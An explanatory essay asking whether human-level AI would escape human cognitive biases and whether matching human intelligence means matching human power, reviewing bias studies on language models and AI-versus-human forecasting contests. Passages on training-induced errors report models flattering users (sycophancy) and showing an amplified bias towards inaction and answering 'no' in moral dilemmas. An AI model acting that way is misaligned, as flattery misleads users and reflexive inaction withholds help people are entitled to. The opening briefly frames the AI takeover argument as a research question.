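# Would human-level AI avoid human errors, and would equal intelligence mean equal capability?

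## What the two questions ask

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence often argue that AI systems may come to pursue goals that people do not share, and that if those systems are also stronger than people, people will lose control of their own future. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out this argument premise by premise to look for flaws ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). A reply, *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, condenses the premises to three: superhuman AI systems will be goal-directed, their goals will be bad, and the systems will be superior enough to overpower humanity.

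Defenders of the last premise often start with an AI system about as intelligent as a person and reason upwards from there. They tend to make two assumptions. The first is that an artificial mind would be free of human biases, so it would make fewer mistakes than a person of the same general ability. The second is that matching human intelligence means matching human power, so the machine could do whatever a clever person could, such as earn money, win allies or run a laboratory. If both are true, a single human-level system is as capable as a person or somewhat more so, and an argument from the sheer number of such systems can start from there.

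An argument about vastly superhuman systems can hold without either assumption, because a mind far enough ahead could make many human errors, start with nothing, and still win. But nobody knows how far ahead is far enough without some account of how mental ability turns into results, and evidence exists only for the human-level case. Bales also points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that showing how AI systems might gain vast power does not yet show that people would lose theirs.

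### Intelligence, capability and power

Whether the second assumption is true depends on what "intelligence" means, and one popular definition makes it true automatically. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They reached that wording after examining more than 70 other definitions, according to the survey *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). A loose reading of their definition equates intelligence with success, which makes two equally intelligent agents equally successful by definition.

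The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to define intelligence in the loose sense, until someone asked whether that made the world's most powerful politicians its most intelligent people. Patel (2026) concedes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that, by that standard, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. A narrower definition, skill with abstract concepts and mental rotation of shapes, avoids this odd conclusion but no longer ties intelligence to power, since physicists do not run the world.

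Legg and Hutter's mathematics is more careful than the slogan. They score an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

where V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. (No computer can calculate K exactly, so the formula is a definition and not a usable test.)

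Υ is a weighted total, so two agents with the same Υ can perform very differently in any one environment. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would earn nearly all the available reward in chess but very little anywhere else, so its Υ is very low. Agents in the real world also start with different things, such as money, a body or a licence to practise medicine, and the formula counts these as part of the environment μ, not the agent π. The formula also ignores speed, since it counts the turns that agent and environment take, not seconds. Legg and Hutter left out computing resources on purpose, because a rat that learned and solved problems like a person would not count as more intelligent than the person for doing it with a smaller brain.

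They also separate a good choice from a good outcome. In one example, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" for each one. The player gets the note by answering "Yes" and loses it by answering "No". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has settled on "Yes". The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who answers "Yes" in that round. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might answer "No" and live, but "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

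The second question depends on a distinction between intelligence and the general ability to reach goals. Kaj Sotala, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that works on AI risk, drew this distinction in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). Sotala ties intelligence to mental faculties, with more intelligent minds being better at finding, inventing and evaluating ways of reaching their goals. An agent's general ability to reach its goals is its "optimization power", a term borrowed from earlier writers on AI risk. This also depends on the agent's allies and resources, and on its ability to get more of them. For Sotala, the crucial danger is that digital minds whose goals differ greatly from humanity's could end up, as a group, with more optimization power than humanity has.

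Optimization power combines practical capability and power, which are worth separating, so together with intelligence there are three terms. Intelligence is the mental ability to find, judge and carry out ways of reaching goals across many kinds of task. Practical capability is what an agent can bring about in its situation, with the resources, information and permissions it has. Power is the ability to change the world or direct others, including through money, allies, authority and trust. If two surgeons are equally skilled but one has lost the right to operate, they have the same intelligence but different practical capability. If the surgeon who can still operate also runs the hospital, the gap in power is even wider.

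The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a similar distinction for a different purpose. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they break intelligence down into capability and power to rebut the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous.

"Human-level" can only mean about as able as a competent person at certain tasks. Those tasks have to be named, because an AI system may match a lawyer at drafting contracts but fall short of a trainee at keeping track of a case for a year. The term is also unclear because being good at something and being quick to learn it are different abilities. *Why intelligence isn't a thing* compares a child, who has few skills but learns fast, with an expert adult with amnesia, who has many skills but learns nothing. The two abilities go together in people, but AI developers usually separate them by training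 a system first and putting it to work afterwards.

### Advantages that are not intelligence

If intelligence and capability are treated as separate things, a system as intelligent as a person could be either less or more capable than one. The best-known argument that it could be more capable is a list of ten advantages of digital agents in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. Four of the ten matter most for a system that is no more intelligent than a person.

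The first is speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, about ten million times as fast. Bostrom infers from the firing rate that when the brain finishes a task within a second, it has had time for only about a hundred steps, one after another. Sotala notes that a mind running even 10 percent faster than its rival gains more than a month of extra thinking in a year.

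Programs can also be copied. A person needs two or three decades of upbringing and schooling before doing most kinds of productive work, whereas a copy of a program starts with everything the original knew and costs only the hardware that runs it. Human groups lose a great deal to conflicting interests, and Bostrom expects a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, to avoid that loss. He also imagines a billion copies of one program merging their databases at intervals, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour.

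Each of these advantages has a condition. Extra processors help only with the part of a job that can run in parallel. If that part is a fraction f, then n processors speed the job up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n), which is Amdahl's law, cited by Sotala. For a job that is 90 percent parallel, a thousand processors give a speed-up of less than tenfold. Sharing memories requires a common format, as Bostrom grants. The copy clan is assumed to have a common goal. Two copies can run the same program and still have opposing goals, such as when each is trying to win its own negotiation, so whether copies of real systems cooperate has to be tested.

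A human-level AI is at a disadvantage in the resources Sotala considers, at least at first. A newly built system has no savings, reputation, legal standing or friends, apart from what its owners lend it.

### Where errors come from

The first question concerns cognitive biases, which are systematic rather than random departures from a stated standard of good reasoning. Anchoring is a standard example. Someone who has just read "Do you intend to allocate more than 74%?" tends to choose a higher allocation than someone who has not, even though the question gives no information about the right amount.

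Sotala sorts the human handicaps into three groups. The first comes from limited computation and from rules of thumb, or heuristics, that no longer fit the environment. When people face a hard question, they answer an easier one. Asked how much a company will have grown in five years, for example, they report how fast it has been growing so far. The second group consists of human-centred assumptions. People picture non-human minds, such as those of gods or machines, as human, even after being explicitly told not to. The third is socially motivated belief. People may have evolved to hold socially useful beliefs whether or not they are true, such as an inflated idea of their own chances, which helps them recruit allies. They may also have evolved to invent respectable reasons for what they already felt.

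Sotala writes that a human mind moved into a computer might try to edit such biases out, while an artificial general intelligence "might never have the biases in the first place". The "might" is fair, but the claim fits a system built from computer-science principles, with little or no resemblance to the human psyche. It was natural to imagine AI that way in 2012. The leading AI systems since then have been language models, which are made differently. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing, a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it on example answers and on ratings, from people or automatic checks, so that it gives answers and takes actions that score well.

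A machine that learned from people in both of those ways can make human-looking errors for more than one reason, and it can also make errors that people do not. Sorting errors by origin makes it possible to predict each kind separately.

| Origin of the error | What it predicts for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Limited computation | Any finite mind may share the error, though more computing power should shrink it |
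| Human evolution and social life | A machine may lack the error |
| Imitation of human text | The machine inherits the error, whatever first caused it in people |
| Training on human ratings | New errors appear, such as flattery |
| Architecture, or gaps in training | The machine has flaws that people of similar overall ability lack |

There is a strong case that human habits come partly from limited computation. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of human thinking to limits on time, computation, and the ability to pass the contents of one brain to another. For example, a computer can solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves by consulting a huge lookup table, while the fastest human solvers take around 50, using methods that fit in a short booklet. The human methods consistently use more moves than necessary, but they are excellent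 for a brain that can't store the table.

Machines also have limits, but different ones from people. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens (pieces of text, each about a word or less), which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. A human lifetime contains less than a million hours of experience. Griffiths therefore expects AI systems to resemble people only where they face the same limits. Sotala cites a finding that, among people, overconfidence and hindsight bias (the feeling, after an event, of having known it would happen) become weaker as general intelligence rises. If machines follow the same pattern, a human-level system would show these biases about as much as a person does, and only a more intelligent system would lose them.

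Sotala's claim is most plausible for errors that come from evolution and social life, but imitation also undermines it most there. Neither a language model nor a program that learns a board game purely by playing against itself has ancestors who needed to impress allies, but the language model is trained on an enormous amount of writing by people with such ancestors. To predict an overconfident author's next sentence well, it has to produce overconfident sentences.

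Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) provide some direct evidence on inheritance in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, repeating each combination three times with different random seeds. They then measured 32 biases in each resulting model by comparing its answers to a neutral prompt and to one containing a bias-inducing element, such as the anchoring question above. The models' bias profiles grouped by pretrained model more than by fine-tuning data, which suggests that the biases come mainly from pretraining. On a standard measure of how well such groups hold together, with a maximum of 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028 and grouping at random 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that outside developers had fine-tuned.

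So pretraining matters more than the examples that come after it, at least in these models, which are small by the standards of 2026. It is less clear whether human text is the cause, because OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining data, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The models also did not simply copy people. On the certainty effect, the human tendency to overvalue a sure thing, the original fine-tuned version of T5 scored 0.17 in the human direction, while OLMo's scored 0.13 in the opposite direction. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned on example answers and not on ratings, so their result does not cover flattery. It is easy to see how ratings could produce it, though. If raters give higher marks to answers that agree with them, training on those marks rewards agreement, including agreement with mistakes.

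An error that looks human may therefore have some other cause. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models, attributes human-like biases in such models to their training data. In its tests, every model favoured the first answer option in the prompt, though less strongly after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example requests and answers). People often favour the first item on a list too, but a model's architecture also has to represent the position of words in some way, and the tendency could just as well begin there. Other flaws have no human counterpart. Chatbots long miscounted the letters in ordinary words, partly because they process text in chunks of several letters.

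Finding out how much of each kind of error current systems show requires measurement. But under this classification, a system can be free of human biases and still have other biases, so evidence that it lacks human biases is not evidence that it has none at all.

### When a biased rule predicts better

Even a mind that really had escaped human biases would not always judge better for it. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, start from a standard result in statistics about rules that learn from a sample of data and then make predictions:

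total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

Bias in this statistical sense is the gap between the truth and what a rule predicts on average, over all the samples it might have been fitted to. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the variation in the data that no rule can predict. A flexible rule can fit almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but with little data it also fits chance patterns in the sample, so its variance is high.

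Their worked example uses 30 noisy temperature readings from an imaginary place where the true seasonal pattern is a cubic curve. A quadratic curve cannot take that shape, so it is biased. A polynomial of degree 10 can, so it is not. The quadratic nonetheless predicts new temperatures better on average, because the degree-10 curve bends itself around the noise. (The cubic, naturally, does best of all, but a forecaster does not know beforehand that the truth is cubic.)

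The same thing happens with rules that people may use. One such rule, take-the-best, can be used to judge which of two cities is larger. It goes through clues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, from most to least reliable, and stops at the first one on which the cities differ. Ignoring the remaining clues is a bias by the textbook standard of weighing all the evidence. Yet across 20 prediction problems, take-the-best predicted more accurately than multiple regression, the usual statistical method for weighing many clues, and used an average of 2.4 clues against regression's 7.7. In one artificial environment that Gigerenzer and Brighton built, however, it predicted less accurately than a version of the rule that accounts for how the clues depend on one another.

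Whether crude rules help a machine depends on how much relevant data it has. With millions of past cases, they add little, and a system that can use all the information probably should. But a machine predicting how a government will respond to a new kind of weapon has as few precedents as anyone else. A language model comes to such a question with leanings from its pretraining. Griffiths suggests thinking of evolution as a kind of pretraining, which gave people the built-in leanings that let them learn from a handful of examples. Some of the model's leanings that show up as biases on a test may likewise help it guess well when it has little data.

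## Do AI systems make the judgement errors people make?

Psychologists usually detect a cognitive bias by asking a question in two versions that should get the same answer. Researchers have put thousands of such questions to language models and found that the models share some human biases, lack others, and have a few that people do not. Despite these biases, the best AI systems have caught up with professional human forecasters in forecasting contests, where errors of judgement lower the score.

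### Three biases, and how to score a model on them

The standard demonstration of anchoring comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They showed people a wheel that stopped at either 10 or 65, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to guess the percentage. People who saw 65 guessed higher than people who saw 10, though the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations.

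In a framing effect, the wording of a choice changes the decision even though the outcomes are the same. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reuses one of Kahneman and Tversky's items. In one version, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the sure $500. In the other, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing, and most people gamble. In total, both versions offer a choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

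Base-rate neglect is a failure to consider how common something is when judging how likely it is in a particular case. Suppose one person in 100 has a disease, and a test detects 90 percent of the people who have it but also gives a positive result to 10 percent of the people who don't. Among 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy people. So only 9 of the 108 people who test positive, or 8.3 percent, have the disease. A person who neglects the base rate says the chance is near 90 percent.

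Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one step:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)

With a base rate of 1 percent, the odds start at 1 to 99 and the test multiplies them by 9, giving 9 to 99, or about 8 percent. With a base rate of 10 percent the answer is 50 percent, and with 30 percent it is 79 percent. Someone who ignores base rates gives roughly the same answer all three times, so a researcher can measure the bias by changing the base rate and checking how much the answers change.

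*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) did this with these figures and a second set, on models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their answers were so close to perfect that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests. Even Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did well. But when Jhang put problems of this kind into prose, Qwen3-8B's answers were off by an average of 30 percentage points, and those of GPT-4o mini, an older small model, by 11. That comparison used only four problems per condition and ran Qwen3-8B through a different service, so the error sizes are rough. Still, a model that can apply Bayes' rule can evidently fail to recognise that a problem written in prose calls for it.

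Anchoring experiments are easy to adapt for language models. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) writes the wheel experiment as three sentences, runs it once with 10 and once with 65, and records the probability the model assigns to each answer from 0 to 100 percent. The model shows anchoring if its average answer is higher with 65 than with 10. Six small open models mostly showed this effect, on this item and on variants of it. Researchers who can see only a model's answers ask the question many times and average the replies.

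A bias score then puts different items on one scale. A common form is

s = k × (average answer with the bias-inducing element − average answer without it) ÷ (n − 1)

where n is the number of answer options and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction people shift. If a model picks option 5 on average on an 11-option scale, and option 6.6 after reading a high anchor, s is 1.6 ÷ 10, or +0.16. A score of zero means that the anchor made no difference. A negative score means that the model moved the opposite way from people, which is also a departure from good reasoning if the added element really is irrelevant.

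### Does thinking longer help?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Psychologists often attribute biases such as anchoring to fast, intuitive thinking, which slower deliberation can correct. If a model's written steps work like human deliberation, a reasoning model should be less biased than a similar model that answers immediately, and its biases should shrink as it writes more steps.

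In October 2026, Kraishan's *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested both predictions on seven models from four families. The study used 30 vignettes about management decisions, five for each of six biases, drawn at random from a published set of 30,000 tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 can run with thinking on or off, so Kraishan compared the two settings of each model. DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 always think, so Kraishan compared them with their non-thinking counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct. The thinking models ran with limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Each model answered each version of each vignette ten times per setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

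The limits were a poor guide to how much reasoning the models did. Claude used an average of 437 tokens at the lowest limit and only 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often ignored the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore compared the bias scores with the number of tokens each model actually used.

Neither prediction held. In all four families the reasoning version had slightly larger biases, ignoring direction, with differences between 0.015 for Qwen and 0.056 for OpenAI. The average difference was 0.031, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so it may be chance. No model's biases shrank reliably as it used more tokens. The direction of the biases was more surprising than their size:

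| Bias | The human tendency | Average score | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards a number just seen | +0.163 | Reliable, in the human direction |
| Framing | Equivalent wordings lead to different choices | −0.336 | Reliable, in the opposite direction |
| Loss aversion | Losses weigh more than equal gains | −0.586 | Opposite in all seven models, but items vary widely |
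| Confirmation | People favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | Opposite in all seven models, not reliable across items |
| Escalation of commitment | People put more into a failing project because of what they have already put in | −0.070 | Opposite in all seven models, not reliable across items |
| Availability | Events seem likelier if examples come easily to mind | −0.035 | No consistent effect |

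Of the six biases, only anchoring ran in the same direction as it does in people. Kraishan suggests that developers may have overcorrected by rewarding rational-sounding answers in training, which could have pushed the models past neutral into the opposite bias. This is a guess, and the loss-aversion figure may not show an error at all. Kraishan notes that an agent that maximised its expected winnings would also score negative on those items. That would mean the two versions of the question aren't equivalent, although the score requires them to be, so a negative score may just mean that the model calculated the expected winnings. The framing result doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that a model can lack a human bias and still be swayed by wording.

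The study used only five vignettes per bias and models from 2025, none of which averaged more than about 3,400 tokens of thinking on any item. The results are therefore weak evidence about a current model that works on a decision for an hour. Kraishan also tested a simple remedy, telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering. Anchoring fell on all five anchoring items, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the original effect, and with so few items the drop falls just short of statistical significance.

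### Why other studies found less anchoring

Jhang summarises conflicting findings on whether reasoning and greater model capability reduce anchoring. The SynAnchors study (2025) compared 11 models and found less anchoring in the larger ones and in reasoning models. Takenami and colleagues (2025) also found that reasoning models anchored less in price negotiations. Lou and Sun (2026), however, found that anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models they tested, even after telling them to reason step by step or ignore the anchor.

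Much of this probably comes down to whether the question has an answer that the model can know. Jhang took 30 anchoring items from SynAnchors and added 20 more, all about factual quantities. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang scored each item by

anchoring index = ln(estimate after high anchor ÷ estimate after low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

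so that 0 means the model ignored the anchors and 1 means its estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did. If the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67, and estimates of 110 and 95 give an index of 0.18. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash already knew so many of the true values that Jhang downgraded the test for them. A model that remembers the length of a river has no use for a hint. Kraishan's vignettes ask for management judgements, such as how much to allocate, and there is no fact to remember. Extra thinking can recover a forgotten fact or catch a slip in arithmetic, but it may have nothing to work with when the anchor is one of the few numbers on the page.

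Anchoring also varies between models. When the anchor supposedly came from a random number generator, Qwen3-8B had an anchoring index of 0.95, meaning it more or less repeated the number, while gpt-oss-120b, a larger reasoning model, had an index of 0.04. The wording of the request also matters, and its effect depends on the model. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one cut Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20. Language models therefore have no single level of anchoring that studies could agree on.

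Studies also score biases differently. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) draws on the same 30,000 tests as Kraishan, but it measures how far a model's answer moves, then divides that by the distance from a reference answer to the model's old or new answer, whichever is farther. If the reference is option 5 and the model moves from option 5 to option 6, this method gives a full-size score of 1, while Kraishan's gives 0.1 on an 11-option scale. Scores from the two studies cannot be compared directly, even for the same bias.

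It is also unclear why models anchor. They may have learned to do so from human text. Or, because a language model predicts its next words from everything in the prompt, a number in the prompt could raise the probability of similar numbers without anything like the human process behind it. Valencia-Clavijo does not claim that models and people anchor by the same mechanism, and none of these experiments can distinguish imitation of human text from an effect of the model's architecture.

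### Beliefs and preferences

The clearest pattern in the bias tests is that models respond differently to questions about what is true and questions about what to choose. Bini and colleagues asked twelve models from 2023 and 2024 sixteen questions from the psychology literature, 100 times each. Ten were about beliefs, such as base rates and the gambler's fallacy, where probability theory gives a right answer. The other six were about preferences, such as the choice between $500 and a gamble. These were judged by expected utility theory, which requires a person to weight the value of each outcome by its probability and to choose consistently.

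These are the results for the four largest recent models, counting a question when more than half of the 100 answers fell into the category:

| Model | Belief questions answered rationally (of 10) | Preference questions answered as most people do (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

The split between belief and preference questions widened as models advanced. On belief questions, the older Gemini 1.0 Pro gave two rational answers, the small 1.5 Flash gave five and 1.5 Pro gave ten. On preference questions, Claude's answers became more human-like and less rational. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four.

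Bini and colleagues suspect that larger models have enough training data and computing capacity to work out the statistics. That fits the idea that some biases come from limited computation and should shrink as models grow. For the preference questions, they suspect the cause is training on human ratings, which rewards answers that people like. Imitating human text would have the same effect, since a better imitator should reproduce human preferences more faithfully. Neither explanation has been tested directly here, because the models differ in size, data and training all at once.

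Another weakness of the classic questions is that a model may have been trained on them and on decades of commentary, which could make its answers look more rational or more human. A textbook gives the correct answer to a base-rate problem, but for a framing problem it usually reports what most people chose. A model that had memorised the literature would therefore look rational about beliefs and human about preferences, which is the pattern these models showed.

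Two further experiments make memorisation a less likely explanation for the whole pattern. In one, the models saw 40 values of a random series and predicted the next ones. Each value followed the rule

x(t) = μ + ρ × x(t−1) + random noise

where ρ sets how much of one value carries over into the next. People tend to expect more carry-over than there is. So did GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, while their larger siblings came close to the true ρ. In the other experiment, models looked at charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. People put more money into shares whose charts have an eye-catching shape, and the larger models followed them more closely than the smaller ones did. Neither task has a famous answer to recite.

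Some of the labels are somewhat questionable. In the $500 item, Bini and colleagues count an answer as rational if the model takes the sure amount both times. They classify a model that gambles both times as "other", although it is just as consistent. When they told the models to act as rational investors who follow expected utility theory, the answers improved only modestly.

Kraishan's results appear to contradict these, since framing and loss aversion are about preferences, and on both the models moved away from human behaviour. But Kraishan tested models at least a generation newer, and used unfamiliar management problems instead of famous gambles. Bini and colleagues also put both versions of an item into a single prompt, where a model could detect that they matched, whereas Kraishan presented each version separately. Any of these differences could have affected the results. The safest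 conclusion is that human-like preferences are not a fixed feature of language models, and that one year's results may not hold for the next year's models.

### Errors that training adds

Some biases are stronger in models than in people, and some don't appear in people at all. Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave models and a representative sample of Americans the same moral dilemmas (*Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, *PNAS*, 2025). People often judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency called omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly than the people did, and usually endorsed doing nothing.

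Most of the models also had a bias towards the word "no", which the human participants did not share. Such a model tends to answer no whether it is asked if someone should do something or if they should refrain from doing it, so rewording the question can reverse its advice. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the fine-tuning that makes them into chatbots, and traced both biases to the fine-tuning. Most of these studies offer weaker evidence about where a bias comes from. Fine-tuning may have this effect because a chatbot that declines to recommend drastic action will seldom upset the person rating it.

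The source of models' preference for the first option listed is harder to identify. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B multiple-choice opinion questions. All three picked the first option 77 to 79 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent expected by chance. Huang and colleagues classify this as a bias produced by training on human feedback, but they did not test models from before that training. In the Salamandra models, at least, the preference existed before instruction tuning, which weakened it.

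Huang and colleagues also found that warning the models about a bias can make them less accurate. A warning made their choices much less dependent on the order of the options, but similar advice lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points on items about anchoring, sunk costs and base rates.

Flattery, or sycophancy, is the best-known error that comes from training on ratings. Researchers can measure it by disagreeing with a model's answer and counting how often the model changes it. Weerasekara and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues which found that fine-tuned models do change their answers under this pressure. The Weerasekara team looked for a subtler error, in which a model picks up a user's faulty reasoning without being asked to agree.

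In one study, researchers generated 24,300 user messages, each displaying one of nine biases, and placed them before decision problems that each test for one of the same nine. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered each problem with no earlier message, with a neutral one and with a biased one. Adding a neutral message made the biases larger in seven of the eight models. This suggests that most tests, which ask a model a single question with no conversation before it, understate how biased the same model is in a chat. But replacing the neutral message with a biased one made the biases significantly smaller in five models and larger in only one, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

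The models also did not pick up the particular bias a user displayed. None of the eight anchored more after reading a message that displayed anchoring than after one that displayed, say, loss aversion. Weerasekara and colleagues think an openly biased message may trigger a model's training to avoid bias. So a model that changes its answer when a user objects does not necessarily adopt the user's way of thinking, and flattery looks like a narrower error than general suggestibility.

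### Forecasting, where nobody can know the answer

The questions in these tests were often written long before the model was trained, so it may have seen them in training. Valencia-Clavijo leaves the famous African-countries item out of the overall rankings for this reason. Forecasting contests avoid the problem because their questions have no answers yet when forecasters submit their probabilities. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched one such contest, FutureEval, as a continuing comparison of AI systems and people. A typical question is how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in the next quarter.

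The scoring rewards honest probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, one team's head-to-head score against another is

100 × ln(probability it gave to what happened ÷ probability the other team gave to what happened)

Suppose the professionals give an event a 90 percent chance and the bots give it 80 percent. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90), or −11.8. If it doesn't, the bots score +69.3, because they had put 20 percent on the actual outcome and the professionals only 10. If such events happen nine times in ten, the bots lose 3.7 points per question on average.

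Overconfidence lowers the score more. A team that says 99 percent about those same events gains a little on the nine in ten that happen, loses heavily on the one that doesn't, and averages 14.4 points per question less than a team that says 90. A team can't improve its expected score by reporting a probability it doesn't believe.

In early September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth. The Cup shows how the best systems do against whoever enters. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

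FutureEval is a stricter comparison of bots with professional forecasters. Metaculus selects the ten bots that do best on questions only bots answer, so none is selected for being lucky on the questions the professionals also answer. It combines the ten bots' forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and does the same for ten professionals, whose predictions the bots cannot see. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). They had won by 20 points per question a year earlier.

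| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero |

For scale, if the professionals always gave 80 percent to the outcome that occurred, bots that always gave it 65 percent would score about −20, and bots that always gave it 79.8 percent would score −0.26. As recently as February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

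Individual people still have a small edge over individual bots. Wilson found that four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot in the summer season, though people took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to a team does not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, because most of the extra bots were weaker and may make the same mistakes, since they are built on similar models.

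### What a near-tie says about bias

The professionals are a demanding standard. In a 2015 study described in the Hindustan Times, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Bots that match forecasters this good are doing better than a competent person would, so any biases left in the bots' forecasts must be small or offset by some other strength.

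Other strengths may partly offset AI systems' errors of judgement. According to Telling the Future, an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. People often rely on gut judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and a system that can do the full analysis has less need for judgement. According to the same article, AI forecasters still sometimes misapply probability, put too much confidence in their own reasoning, and miss connections that a person would see. A head-to-head score combines these strengths and flaws, so a slightly overconfident bot with excellent research can tie with a careful person who read less.

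The contest score also reflects the whole system, not only the language model inside it. Metaculus prompts its own bots to describe one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to, and to give extra weight to the status quo. Psychologists recommend much the same exercises to people. Developers can go further, as the Hindustan Times explains, by giving a bot only the data that existed before a past event, changing its instructions and running the forecast again. People can't practise this way because they can't forget the outcome between attempts. So even if language models have biases of their own, developers have an unusually good way to find and correct for those that hurt forecasts.

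Metaculus reports that in the spring season the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The example of 90 and 80 percent produces the same pattern, where the bolder team usually wins by a little but occasionally loses by a lot. This hints that the bots were more cautious than the professionals, though other explanations are possible and 99 questions is a small sample.

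ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI models with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the two had probably reached parity. Earlier that year, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, had pointed out that people were still well ahead on questions taken from prediction markets. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) compares Brier scores, which are the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The superforecasters scored about 0.039 and the best AI 0.059, roughly the scores they would get by always giving the right outcome a probability of 80 percent and 76 percent respectively.

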